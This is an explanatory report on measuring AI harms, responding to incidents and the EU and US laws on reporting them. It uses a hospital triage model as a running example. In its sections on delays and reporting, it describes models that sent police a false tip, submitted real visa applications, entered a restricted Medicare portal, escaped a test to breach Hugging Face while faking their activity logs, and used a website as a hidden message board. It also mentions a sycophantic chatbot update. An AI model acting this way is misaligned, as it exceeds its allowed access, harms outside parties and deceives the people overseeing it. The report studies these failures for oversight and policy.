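Before assigning a phase, the analyst corrects the incident counts for delay, exposure and public attention. If only 20% of past incidents reached the database within a month, three incidents last month suggest a true figure of about 15. The analyst then divides the corrected count by a measure of exposure. Finally, the analyst uses a statistical model and the number of Google searches on the subject to estimate how much of the remaining change follows public attention.

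A rule then assigns the phase based on the current level of incidents and the trend over the past three months. It compares the level with the series' own average, so a type of incident that had always been frequent would look normal.

### News reports compared with collision records

Abraham and colleagues tested the method on 75 self-driving incidents in AIID from July 2014 to February 2025. The mean delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. The curve they fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days, so a few very late reports account for most of that average. In 57% of months, the database had no such incident.

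California provides an unusually good check, because companies testing self-driving cars there must report the miles they drive and, within ten days, every collision. From January 2019 to February 2025, AIID recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for a two-month delay in the news raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

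The team then assigned phases from each source separately. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was

(15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.06

where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This test was somewhat harsh on the news data. AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put them automatically in the first phase, while the collision records never fell in that phase. More than half of the disagreement was therefore inevitable with so few incidents. Among the other months, about a third matched. Combining the data by quarter or by year might have given a better result, though with less use as an early warning.

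News coverage can move in the opposite direction from harm. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collision reports fell from six to eight a month to almost none. But the number of self-driving incidents recorded in AIID rose over the following months, which the researchers attribute to the media coverage.

Correcting incident counts for miles driven was of limited help. From December 2020 to November 2024, AIID recorded 39 incidents while self-driving cars covered 23.4 million miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate appeared to fall over time, and Abraham and colleagues suggest that growth in driving explains the number of incidents, rather than an increase in danger. But the fall was not statistically significant, and some of the incidents happened outside California, so the mileage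 figures don't cover them.

### Expert judgement and its limits

Because of these results, Abraham and colleagues want people who know the industry to decide the phase, with the model as one source of evidence. To show how this could work, they read the AIID reports themselves. They left out Tesla, whose cars had human supervisors, and concentrated on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, and that miles driven would therefore determine most of the risk. From the reports, they picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022, and its withdrawal in October 2023.

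According to the paper, this reasoning identified two of the most important changes in the collision records, but the match is loose. The nearest changes that the statistical method found in those records were six months and two months earlier, in December 2021 and August 2023. The researchers also had the collision records when they wrote the paper, and no independent panel took part. A fairer test would give outside experts only the news reports, ask them to name the phases, and then compare their answers with the collision records.

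Experts are still useful, because someone who knows that Cruise has taken its cars off the road will not mistake a burst of articles for a burst of crashes. But monitoring is supposed to check whether companies have made their cars less safe, and a panel that assumes they haven't could overlook a bad software update.

The paper's other case study, on deepfakes, has no official records to check against. It covers 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To measure exposure, the team counted the stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every two years. After the corrections, risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for 43 months. The paper calls this phase "endemic, unmitigated".

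The rise persisted under most changes to the model's settings, but the phase label was less robust. The paper's six-phase rules classify the 43 months as "endemic, mitigated", but the researchers overrode this because they saw no evidence that any intervention had worked. When they divided the data into five periods instead of three, the last period, from February 2025, became "rare, mitigated", even though it had 13.2 incidents a month, more than any earlier period. The risk looked low only because the number of stars had grown even faster than the number of incidents.

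Stars are a weak measure of how many deepfakes people make. They reflect interest among programmers and leave out commercial apps, which need no programming skill. An authority that relied on this correction could conclude that the problem was shrinking in the months when the database recorded it most often.

The paper also reports a significant drop in deepfake risk after TikTok tightened its rules in August 2020. AIID was then recording about one deepfake incident every three or four months, and the comparison used the three months on either side of the change, so one or two incidents could have produced the whole effect.

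### Harms that reports cannot measure

Some harms are too diffuse for any victim to recognise. When a credit-scoring model wrongly rejects applicants, each sees a single refusal, and the pattern is visible only across thousands of them. Sidhu and colleagues note that providers may also be unable to detect such harms and would depend on the people affected to report them. A few reports could show that the problem exists, but measuring it would require the lender's records.

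Incident reports have a similar gap for private harms. Few people report a conversation about suicide, and those who die can't, so Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies instead. They recommend the same for very common harms, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent. As a harm becomes common, each new case is less likely to make the news, so the count of reported incidents could level off while the harm continues to grow. A survey works well here because even a modest sample would include many victims.

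For other harms, exposure data is missing. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often facial recognition leads US police to arrest the wrong person. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024. Federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches over several years, but nobody keeps a full count of searches by state and local police, who run most of them. The team classified the trend as unknown.

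The risk from deliberate attacks is even harder to estimate, because attackers conceal what they do and failed attempts usually go unreported. The team tried to find out whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were causing more data breaches. In annual figures from the telecoms company Verizon, recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the breaches were at firms of unknown size, so it was unclear whether breaches at large firms had risen or fallen. No source recorded which attacks had used AI or how many had failed.

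Fraud victims often don't know whether AI played a part. In 2025, the FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud, up from 48,000 the year before, and about 4,400 of them mentioned AI. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or a consumer organisation, which would mean about 20 victims for every complaint. Convincing deepfakes were not yet widely available when those surveys were done. If people are now less likely to recognise fraud, the true number of victims could be higher than that ratio implies.

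## Responding to an alarm or a report

When a monitor raises an alarm or a nurse files a report, hospital staff using the triage model may have only hours to decide whether patients are in danger, so they can't wait for a good estimate of risk across the population. They confirm that the signal is real, grade its severity, contain the harm, preserve evidence, find the cause, fix it, check that the fix worked and tell the people affected. These steps often overlap. A hospital may have to switch the model off before anyone knows what went wrong, and it should usually tell patients well before the investigation ends.

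### Working through an alarm

Suppose a monitor signals that the complaints reaching the triage model have changed. An analyst first checks the raw records for a data fault, such as a broken export that left a column blank. The alarm is false if the fault affects only the monitor's copy of the data, but if the model reads the same faulty data, patients are at risk even though the mix of patients hasn't changed.

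Rotalinti and colleagues suggest then checking whether performance has fallen, whether the patients or measurements have changed, and whether anyone has redefined the labels. These checks can point to likely causes but don't prove one. They grade severity by the speed, size, cause and likely impact of the change. A sudden, large change in a triage system may justify suspending it at once, while a slow, small change in a screening tool may need only closer monitoring and recalibration at the next scheduled maintenance.

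Containing the harm can destroy evidence. If the provider overwrites the current model with an older one, nobody can rerun the version that ranked the woman with the brain bleed as able to wait. Staff should first save the inputs, outputs, model version and settings, along with a record of recent changes and who approved them. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), these include tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and stronger controls before a system resumes operation.

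Investigators also have to find out how many other cases there are, and the first count is often too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The search found three but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

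A fall in errors after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked, because hospitals tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably be better anyway. Running the corrected system on the saved cases and then on new patients gives stronger evidence. Even then, confirming that the rate of missed patients is back to 20 per thousand would take about twelve days of pooled data, plus the wait for labels.

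### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Works best when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback: restore the previous version or settings | A recent change caused the fault | The old version may no longer suit current patients |
| Recalibration: adjust the probabilities or the warning threshold | The model still ranks patients well, but its probabilities are too high or too low | It cannot restore lost information |
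| Retraining: fit the model to newer data | The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed for good, and the labels are reliable | The new model learns any errors in the labels |
| Restricted use: stop using the model for some patients or tasks | Staff can identify the patients affected | Busy staff may use it for them anyway |
| Withdrawal: stop using it altogether | The model does worse than staff without it, or nobody can explain a serious harm | Patients lose whatever benefit it gave |

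Rollback is usually the fastest response, which is why OpenAI chose it for GPT-4o. The hospitals could also restore the form's free-text box instead of rolling back the model.

Recalibration suits a bad flu season in which 120 of every 1,000 arrivals need urgent care instead of 100. If this is pure label shift, the analyst can correct each patient's odds exactly:

new odds = old odds × (0.12/0.88) / (0.10/0.90) = old odds × 1.23

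A patient with a 10% risk now has a 12% risk, and one with a 2.5% risk now has about 3.1%. The patients' order by risk stays the same. Recalibration would help less with the switch to codes. It could raise the risk for everyone with the code "headache", but it couldn't distinguish patients whose headache was sudden from the rest.

Retraining could help the model make better use of the other information in the record, but retraining needs correct labels. Of every 1,000 arrivals, 100 need urgent care, and the original model misses 20 of them. Suppose ten of those 20 go home and later seek help elsewhere, so the hospital's records list them as not urgent. A model trained on those records learns that patients like them can wait. Testing on the same records would not expose the problem. In those records, the original model appears to miss ten of 90 urgent patients, or 11%, when it actually misses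 20%. A provider comparing two versions this way might well choose the one that repeats the old mistakes.

Successful treatment also contaminates labels. If treatment cuts deterioration among flagged patients from 40% to 10%, as in the earlier example, a model retrained on the records would give such patients a 10% risk. If it warned staff only above 20%, the warnings would stop and the deterioration rate would return to 40%. The next retraining would raise the risk estimate and restart the warnings. To avoid this, the provider needs the records of staff responses and the hand-labelled audit sample described earlier.

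### Thresholds for the triage model

Thresholds are best set before an alarm, when nobody is under pressure to move them. Rotalinti and colleagues distinguish a warning threshold from an action threshold, and note that triage may need much lower thresholds than screening because even a small rise in missed patients can be dangerous.

The threshold for suspending the model should depend on how well nurses do without it. If they miss 25 patients per thousand, the 200 hospitals and the provider could agree on these rules:

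| Result | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint field changes by more than chance would explain, with a PSI above 0.1 | Check the data that day, then audit 400 records | Provider's monitoring team |
| An audit of 400 records finds 13 or more missed patients | Warn nurses and audit 2,000 new records | Provider's medical director |
| The audit of 2,000 finds more than 50 missed patients | Suspend the model at all sites | Provider's medical director |
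| A patient suffers serious harm after a wrong ranking | Stop using the model for similar patients at that hospital until a doctor reviews the case | Senior emergency doctor on duty |

For the larger audit, each hospital reviews ten records, which takes less than two hours at ten minutes each. If the model still misses 20 patients per thousand, the larger audit has about a 5% chance of finding more than 50 missed patients. The monthly audit of 400 records has about a 6% chance of triggering the larger one, so together they would wrongly suspend the model about once in 27 years. If the rate rises to 30 per thousand, the larger audit leads to suspension about 90% of the time, but the monthly audit triggers it in only about 40% of months. Suspension would then take almost three months on average, and hospitals that want it sooner would need a larger monthly audit.

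Under these rules, the switch to codes should not lead to suspension. With the codes, the model misses 22 patients per thousand, while nurses alone miss 25, so switching the model off would add 600 missed patients a month. Restoring the free-text box is better. The comparison assumes that nurses can still triage as well as they did before they had the model, which hospitals should check occasionally.

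Each hospital also needs the right to suspend the model without the provider's consent, because the provider may lose money from a suspension. At Michigan, a committee made the decision about the sepsis model, but a committee that meets monthly can't respond overnight, so someone on duty needs the same authority.

Neither the provider nor the hospitals can investigate properly alone. The provider can see that complaints at all 200 sites turned into codes on 1 March, but not what happened to the patients. It could send each hospital a list of the patients with affected codes whom the model ranked as able to wait, and the hospital could look up their outcomes.

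### Alert fatigue

Staff who investigate repeated false alarms start to skip the checks. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the burden of checking alerts may grow as AI systems and their monitors expand. If the 200 hospitals had ten real faults a year and their charts caught them all, only about 4% of alarms would be real, given the roughly 250 false alarms estimated earlier.

A second test on new data can filter out many false alarms. If it has a 5% false alarm rate and catches 80% of real faults, about 12 false alarms and 8 real ones remain, so roughly 40% of the alarms that reach a senior doctor are real. However, the second test misses two real faults, and the provider has to wait for more data. The provider can also group alarms with a common cause. For example, the switch to codes would set off monitors at every hospital, but one investigation would be enough.

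Nurses can also tire of the model's own warnings, as they did in Michigan, so a more sensitive model can protect fewer patients. Suppose a model detects 70 of 100 deteriorating patients and nurses act on 90% of its warnings, so 63 patients get help. With a lower warning threshold, the model detects 85, but the extra false warnings lead nurses to act on only 60% of warnings, so 51 patients get help.

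### Three delays

After an event, time passes before anyone detects it, before the people affected hear of it, and before someone corrects the cause. In the triage case, the codes add about 13 missed patients each day they stay in use. Two cases from 2026 show how differently the time can be split among detection, notification and correction.

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but did not mention submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description, although the website did not describe the perpetrator. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic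 discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". The harm was limited because the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators, but Anthropic had no control over that. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

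In the other case, a research model at OpenAI entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August but waited about a month before emailing the government at a general address. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, received the notice on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

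| | Philadelphia | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | 18 June |
| Detection | 28 September | August |
| Notification | 7 October | 10 September |
| Total delay before notification | 81 days | 84 days |
| Correction | Live internet access off by 9 October | Stronger safeguards set out on 28 September |

The totals are almost the same, but detection took 72 of the 81 days in Philadelphia. A rule requiring companies to notify those affected within three days of detection would have saved only six days there, but almost four weeks in Australia.

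Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Early findings may be wrong, but a company can mark them as provisional and correct them later. With an earlier warning, Services Australia could have started checking its own logs while OpenAI was still investigating.

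Slow detection also lets a fault recur. Hoefer describes another Anthropic test, in which a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model used the real website and submitted 20 incomplete applications across May and August. Noticing and stopping this in May would have prevented the later applications.

People can correct a problem quickly once they know about it. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had gained improper access to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes, but by then the access had been open for several weeks.

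### Changes approved in advance

The approval process can delay corrections to a medical AI model. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and the review can take months. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get specific changes approved in advance. As Rotalinti and colleagues describe it, the plan sets out the changes, how the manufacturer will validate them, and how it will reverse an update that worsens performance. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

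Suppose the FDA regulates the triage model as a device, and the provider's plan allows recalibration when the share of urgent patients changes. The plan requires the new version to miss no more patients than the old one on a fresh set of hand-labelled cases. In a bad flu season, the provider could then update the model as soon as it had labelled enough cases and the new version had passed the test.

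The same plan would not help with the switch to codes if it covered only models that read free text. The provider would need a new review to release a model built for codes. Meanwhile, the hospitals could restore the text box or stop using the model without the FDA's approval. A provider might also recalibrate because the plan allows it, even when the model needs a change that the plan doesn't cover. If the plan let the provider validate updates on routine hospital records instead of hand-labelled cases, a model retrained on contaminated labels could pass validation.

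## Deciding whether an incident must be reported to an authority

Restoring the free-text box would fix the fault in the triage model, but the provider might still have to report it to an authority. As of December 2026, the reporting duties written specifically for AI come from the EU and three US states. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include emergency triage software, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 covers frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to Fischer and Presta. Separate rules cover car crashes and faults in medical devices.

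| Law | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident with at least a reasonably likely link to the system | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened; for some systems, the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
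| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services; if danger is imminent, an authority such as the police | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
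| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (both from 2027) | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as in California | State authorities | 72 hours |

A market surveillance authority is a national body that enforces product rules. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its use is on a list of sensitive ones, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. It also covers AI in some regulated products, including many medical devices. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these outcomes:

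- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters for triage because software that ranks patients doesn't injure anyone by itself. The ranking made the woman with the brain bleed wait, which should count as indirectly causing her harm. If a nurse had overruled the ranking in time, there would be nothing to report, because the list covers only harms that have already happened.

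The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. In the invented case, a doctor discovered the error on 20 March. If the hospital told the provider that day, the report would be due by 4 April, or by 30 March if the woman had died. The provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

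It also has to investigate. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This is another reason to save a copy of the model before restoring an older version.

Only the hospitals see patients' outcomes, so the provider depends on Article 26 of the Act, which requires deployers who identify a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

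Medical devices are a large exception. If the triage model counts as a medical device, as software that guides treatment often does, the AI Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the provider reports deaths and injuries under the rules for medical devices. The same exception applies to other listed uses where the provider already has an equivalent reporting duty. A count of Article 73 reports alone would therefore miss most injuries from medical AI.

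### What the 2026 delay changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The delay applies only to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they seem to bind almost nobody yet, because they apply to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is postponed. Article 26, which requires hospitals to pass on what they know, is also postponed.

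The amended Article 111 supports this reading. If a high-risk system is on the market before the new start date, the Act's rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The main exception is the list of banned practices, which applies regardless. The regulation doesn't cover how this affects incident reports, but it is hard to see how an authority could demand one now for a system already in use.

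For some systems, the exemption could last much longer than the delay, because it covers a type of system, not just the copies already sold. If the triage provider sells its model to one EU hospital in November 2027, it can sell the same design to 199 more in 2028 without having to report incidents under Article 73. The switch to codes would not end the exemption, because it changes the model's inputs, not its design. Retraining might end it, which gives the provider a reason to delay an update that patients need. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, and these might include a model built for public hospitals.

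Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release according to a written plan. The European Union dropped the single mandatory template it had intended for these plans. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules start.

The Commission also had to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September but does not appear to have adopted a final version. Sidhu and colleagues still used the draft in 2026. Providers therefore lack a final official answer to questions such as how likely a causal link must be before they have to report.

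Once the duty takes effect, some reports will go to the AI Office instead of a national authority. These are reports about high-risk systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model (with exceptions, including medical devices) and about systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The 2026 delay did not affect Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company that places such a model on the EU market must comply wherever it is based (amended text compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The company must keep track of serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay".

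The Act doesn't say how many days that allows. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for the first report:

| Serious incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
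| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, and others must show this another way. Unlike the Code's list of outcomes, the Act's doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and this difference is central to the dispute over Hugging Face.

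### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
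- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

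The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, according to the law's text on the legal website Counsel Stack. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. The report to the state needs only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, and the developer can amend the report later. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a developer that doesn't comply, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

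Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that members of the public can also submit reports through the state's portal. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could alert the state to a danger before an incident, but they do not replace incident reports.

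New York and Illinois will give companies 72 hours to report an incident. Because they use essentially the same definition, companies will report the same few events sooner under the shorter deadline. Fischer and Presta find that no case of AI agents escaping their limits has yet clearly met the definition.

### Federal demands and voluntary guidance

No federal law clearly requires AI companies to report such cases. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted real visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process.

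The same month, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), whose practices include notifying the government but create no legal duty to do so. It defines a control incident as significant actions that an AI agent takes without instruction and that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition doesn't require anyone outside the company to be affected, and the document also defines near misses. It is much broader than SB 53 on escaped agents.

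### Three cases

The table shows how the definitions apply to the triage model's decline after the switch to codes, a chatbot update that causes the model to flatter users, and an agent that breaks into another company's systems. We assume that Article 73 has taken effect and that the triage model is not a medical device.

| | Triage model's decline | Sycophantic update | Agent breaches another company |
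|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Each serious injury, but not the decline itself | No, for an ordinary chatbot | Only if the agent is a high-risk system and a listed harm follows |
| Article 55 | No | Only if the company can link it to a listed harm, such as a death | Disputed |
| California's definition | No | Almost certainly not | No, in the state's view of the Hugging Face breach |
| Federal guidance (voluntary) | No | No | Yes, if nobody instructed the agent to do it |

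Suppose that ten of the 4,000 patients whom the original triage model misses each month suffer serious harm. After the switch to codes, the model misses 4,400 a month, and at the same rate 11 of them suffer serious harm. If every hospital and the provider met their reporting duties, authorities would receive 132 reports a year instead of 120. If the hospitals were spread evenly over ten EU countries, each national authority would receive about 13 reports instead of 12. National authorities have to pass these reports on to the Commission, but even the combined figures would barely show the change, because a yearly total of 120 typically varies by about 11 through chance alone.

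Each report would also describe only one patient. The decline leads to 4,800 more missed patients a year. About 4,788 of them come to no serious harm, so nobody has to report their cases or the decline as a whole.

Article 73 mentions one kind of collective harm, a "widespread infringement", which has a two-day deadline. This is an act or omission that breaks EU law protecting individuals and harms people in several countries. A model that becomes slightly less accurate doesn't necessarily break such a law, but the decline might amount to unlawful discrimination if most of the extra patients it misses are women. The definition of a serious incident sets no minimum severity for breaches of fundamental rights, so such a breach is probably the easiest way for many small harms to become reportable.

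Even if patients were harmed, California's SB 53 would not apply to the triage model unless it ran on a frontier model. Even then, a wrong ranking during ordinary use would be unlikely to count as a loss of control.

OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, before any of these duties applied. Suppose a company released a similar update today to 500 million people, and it caused a serious mental health crisis in one of every million users, or 500 people. At OpenAI's published rate of 0.15%, about 750,000 of those users would show possible signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week even without the update. Chance alone would typically change that number by about 870, so 500 more would not stand out.

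The company would therefore have no event to report under Article 55, even if hundreds of crises had gone unrecognised. If a family then blamed the chatbot for a relative's death and the company found a link reasonably likely, the Code would require a report within ten days.

California's definition excludes even more. The chatbot flatters its users but doesn't deceive its developer, and it would be hard to describe flattery as a loss of control. Even 60 deaths would probably not count as harm from a catastrophic risk, because they would have to come from a single incident involving a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime, or an escape from control.

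When an agent breaks into another company's systems, the incident is easier to recognise because it is a single event with an identifiable victim. But whether the laws require a report depends mostly on harm to people or property, and an alarming breach can do little harm to either.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and let outside researchers investigate parts of it.

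At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

This conclusion seems right for most of the definition, since there were no reports of deaths or injuries, or of damage anywhere near $1 billion. It is less clear for the part about deception. METR, a non-profit that studied the breach with OpenAI's permission, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception only in tests designed to elicit it, and this test was meant to measure hacking ability. The breach might have qualified if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The spokesperson's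 statement treats the breach as a cybersecurity incident and doesn't address that question.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but called for a stronger SB 53 after the breach. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the current law.

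In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. In November, the Commission asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Several civil society groups want the Commission, if necessary, to evaluate the models itself, impose fines and remove models from the market.

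OpenAI notified the AI Office, but it is unclear whether the law required it to. According to Fischer and Presta, the breach arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident because it did not lead to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidelines are not binding. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Article 55 applies to companies that place models on the market, and a company could argue that a model still in internal tests is not on the market yet.

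In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) instead consider the breach reportable, though they warn that future incidents may not be. There are reasonable arguments for this view. The definition includes indirect harm, and a court might treat damage to a company's computer systems as serious harm to property. OpenAI had also signed the Code of Practice, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

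A voluntary code can't extend the Act, however, so whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report depends largely on how serious the damage to Hugging Face was. If the damage was minor, the argument against a legal duty looks somewhat stronger on the wording of the Act alone. OpenAI still had good reason to report, because a company that relies on the Code to show that it complies takes a risk if it ignores one of the Code's deadlines.

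OpenAI did not report every such case. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents targeted in May. The independent researchers who made the incident public said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks. It also filed no report when its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly, and notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be.

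GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would remove most of the doubt about whether cases like Hugging Face must be reported. It would help less with the triage model or the sycophantic chatbot, because their harm appears as a change in a rate rather than as a recognisable event. To cover those cases, a law would need to require providers to report when their own monitoring shows that harm has become more common. The EU's medical-device rules already require such reports for significant increases in less serious incidents.

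## What authorities need in order to act on the reports

Suppose a law did require the triage provider to report that missed patients had risen from 20 to 22 per thousand. The report would protect patients only if the authority that received it could do six things:

- Receive and merge reports. If hospitals in ten countries report injuries separately, someone has to notice that they all involve the same model.
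- Obtain exposure data. Without the number of patients triaged, by hospital and model version, the authority can't tell whether the rate has risen.
- Investigate independently. Its own staff or outside experts would rerun the model on saved cases, once with free text and once with codes, instead of relying on the provider's explanation.
- Order a correction or withdrawal. A provider that is about to release a new version may prefer to wait.
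- Publish findings. Hospitals that use a competitor's model may have adopted the same codes.
- Check that the fix worked. For the triage model, this takes about twelve days of data from all 200 hospitals.

Among the authorities that already receive reports about AI, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, comes closest to having all six capacities.

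| | NHTSA | FDA | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive and merge reports | Yes | Receives them, but AI products are hard to pick out | One portal, for frontier models only | Several bodies, with no duty to combine reports |
| Obtain exposure data | Only by asking during an investigation | Not in the reports | Not in the reports | Not in the reports |
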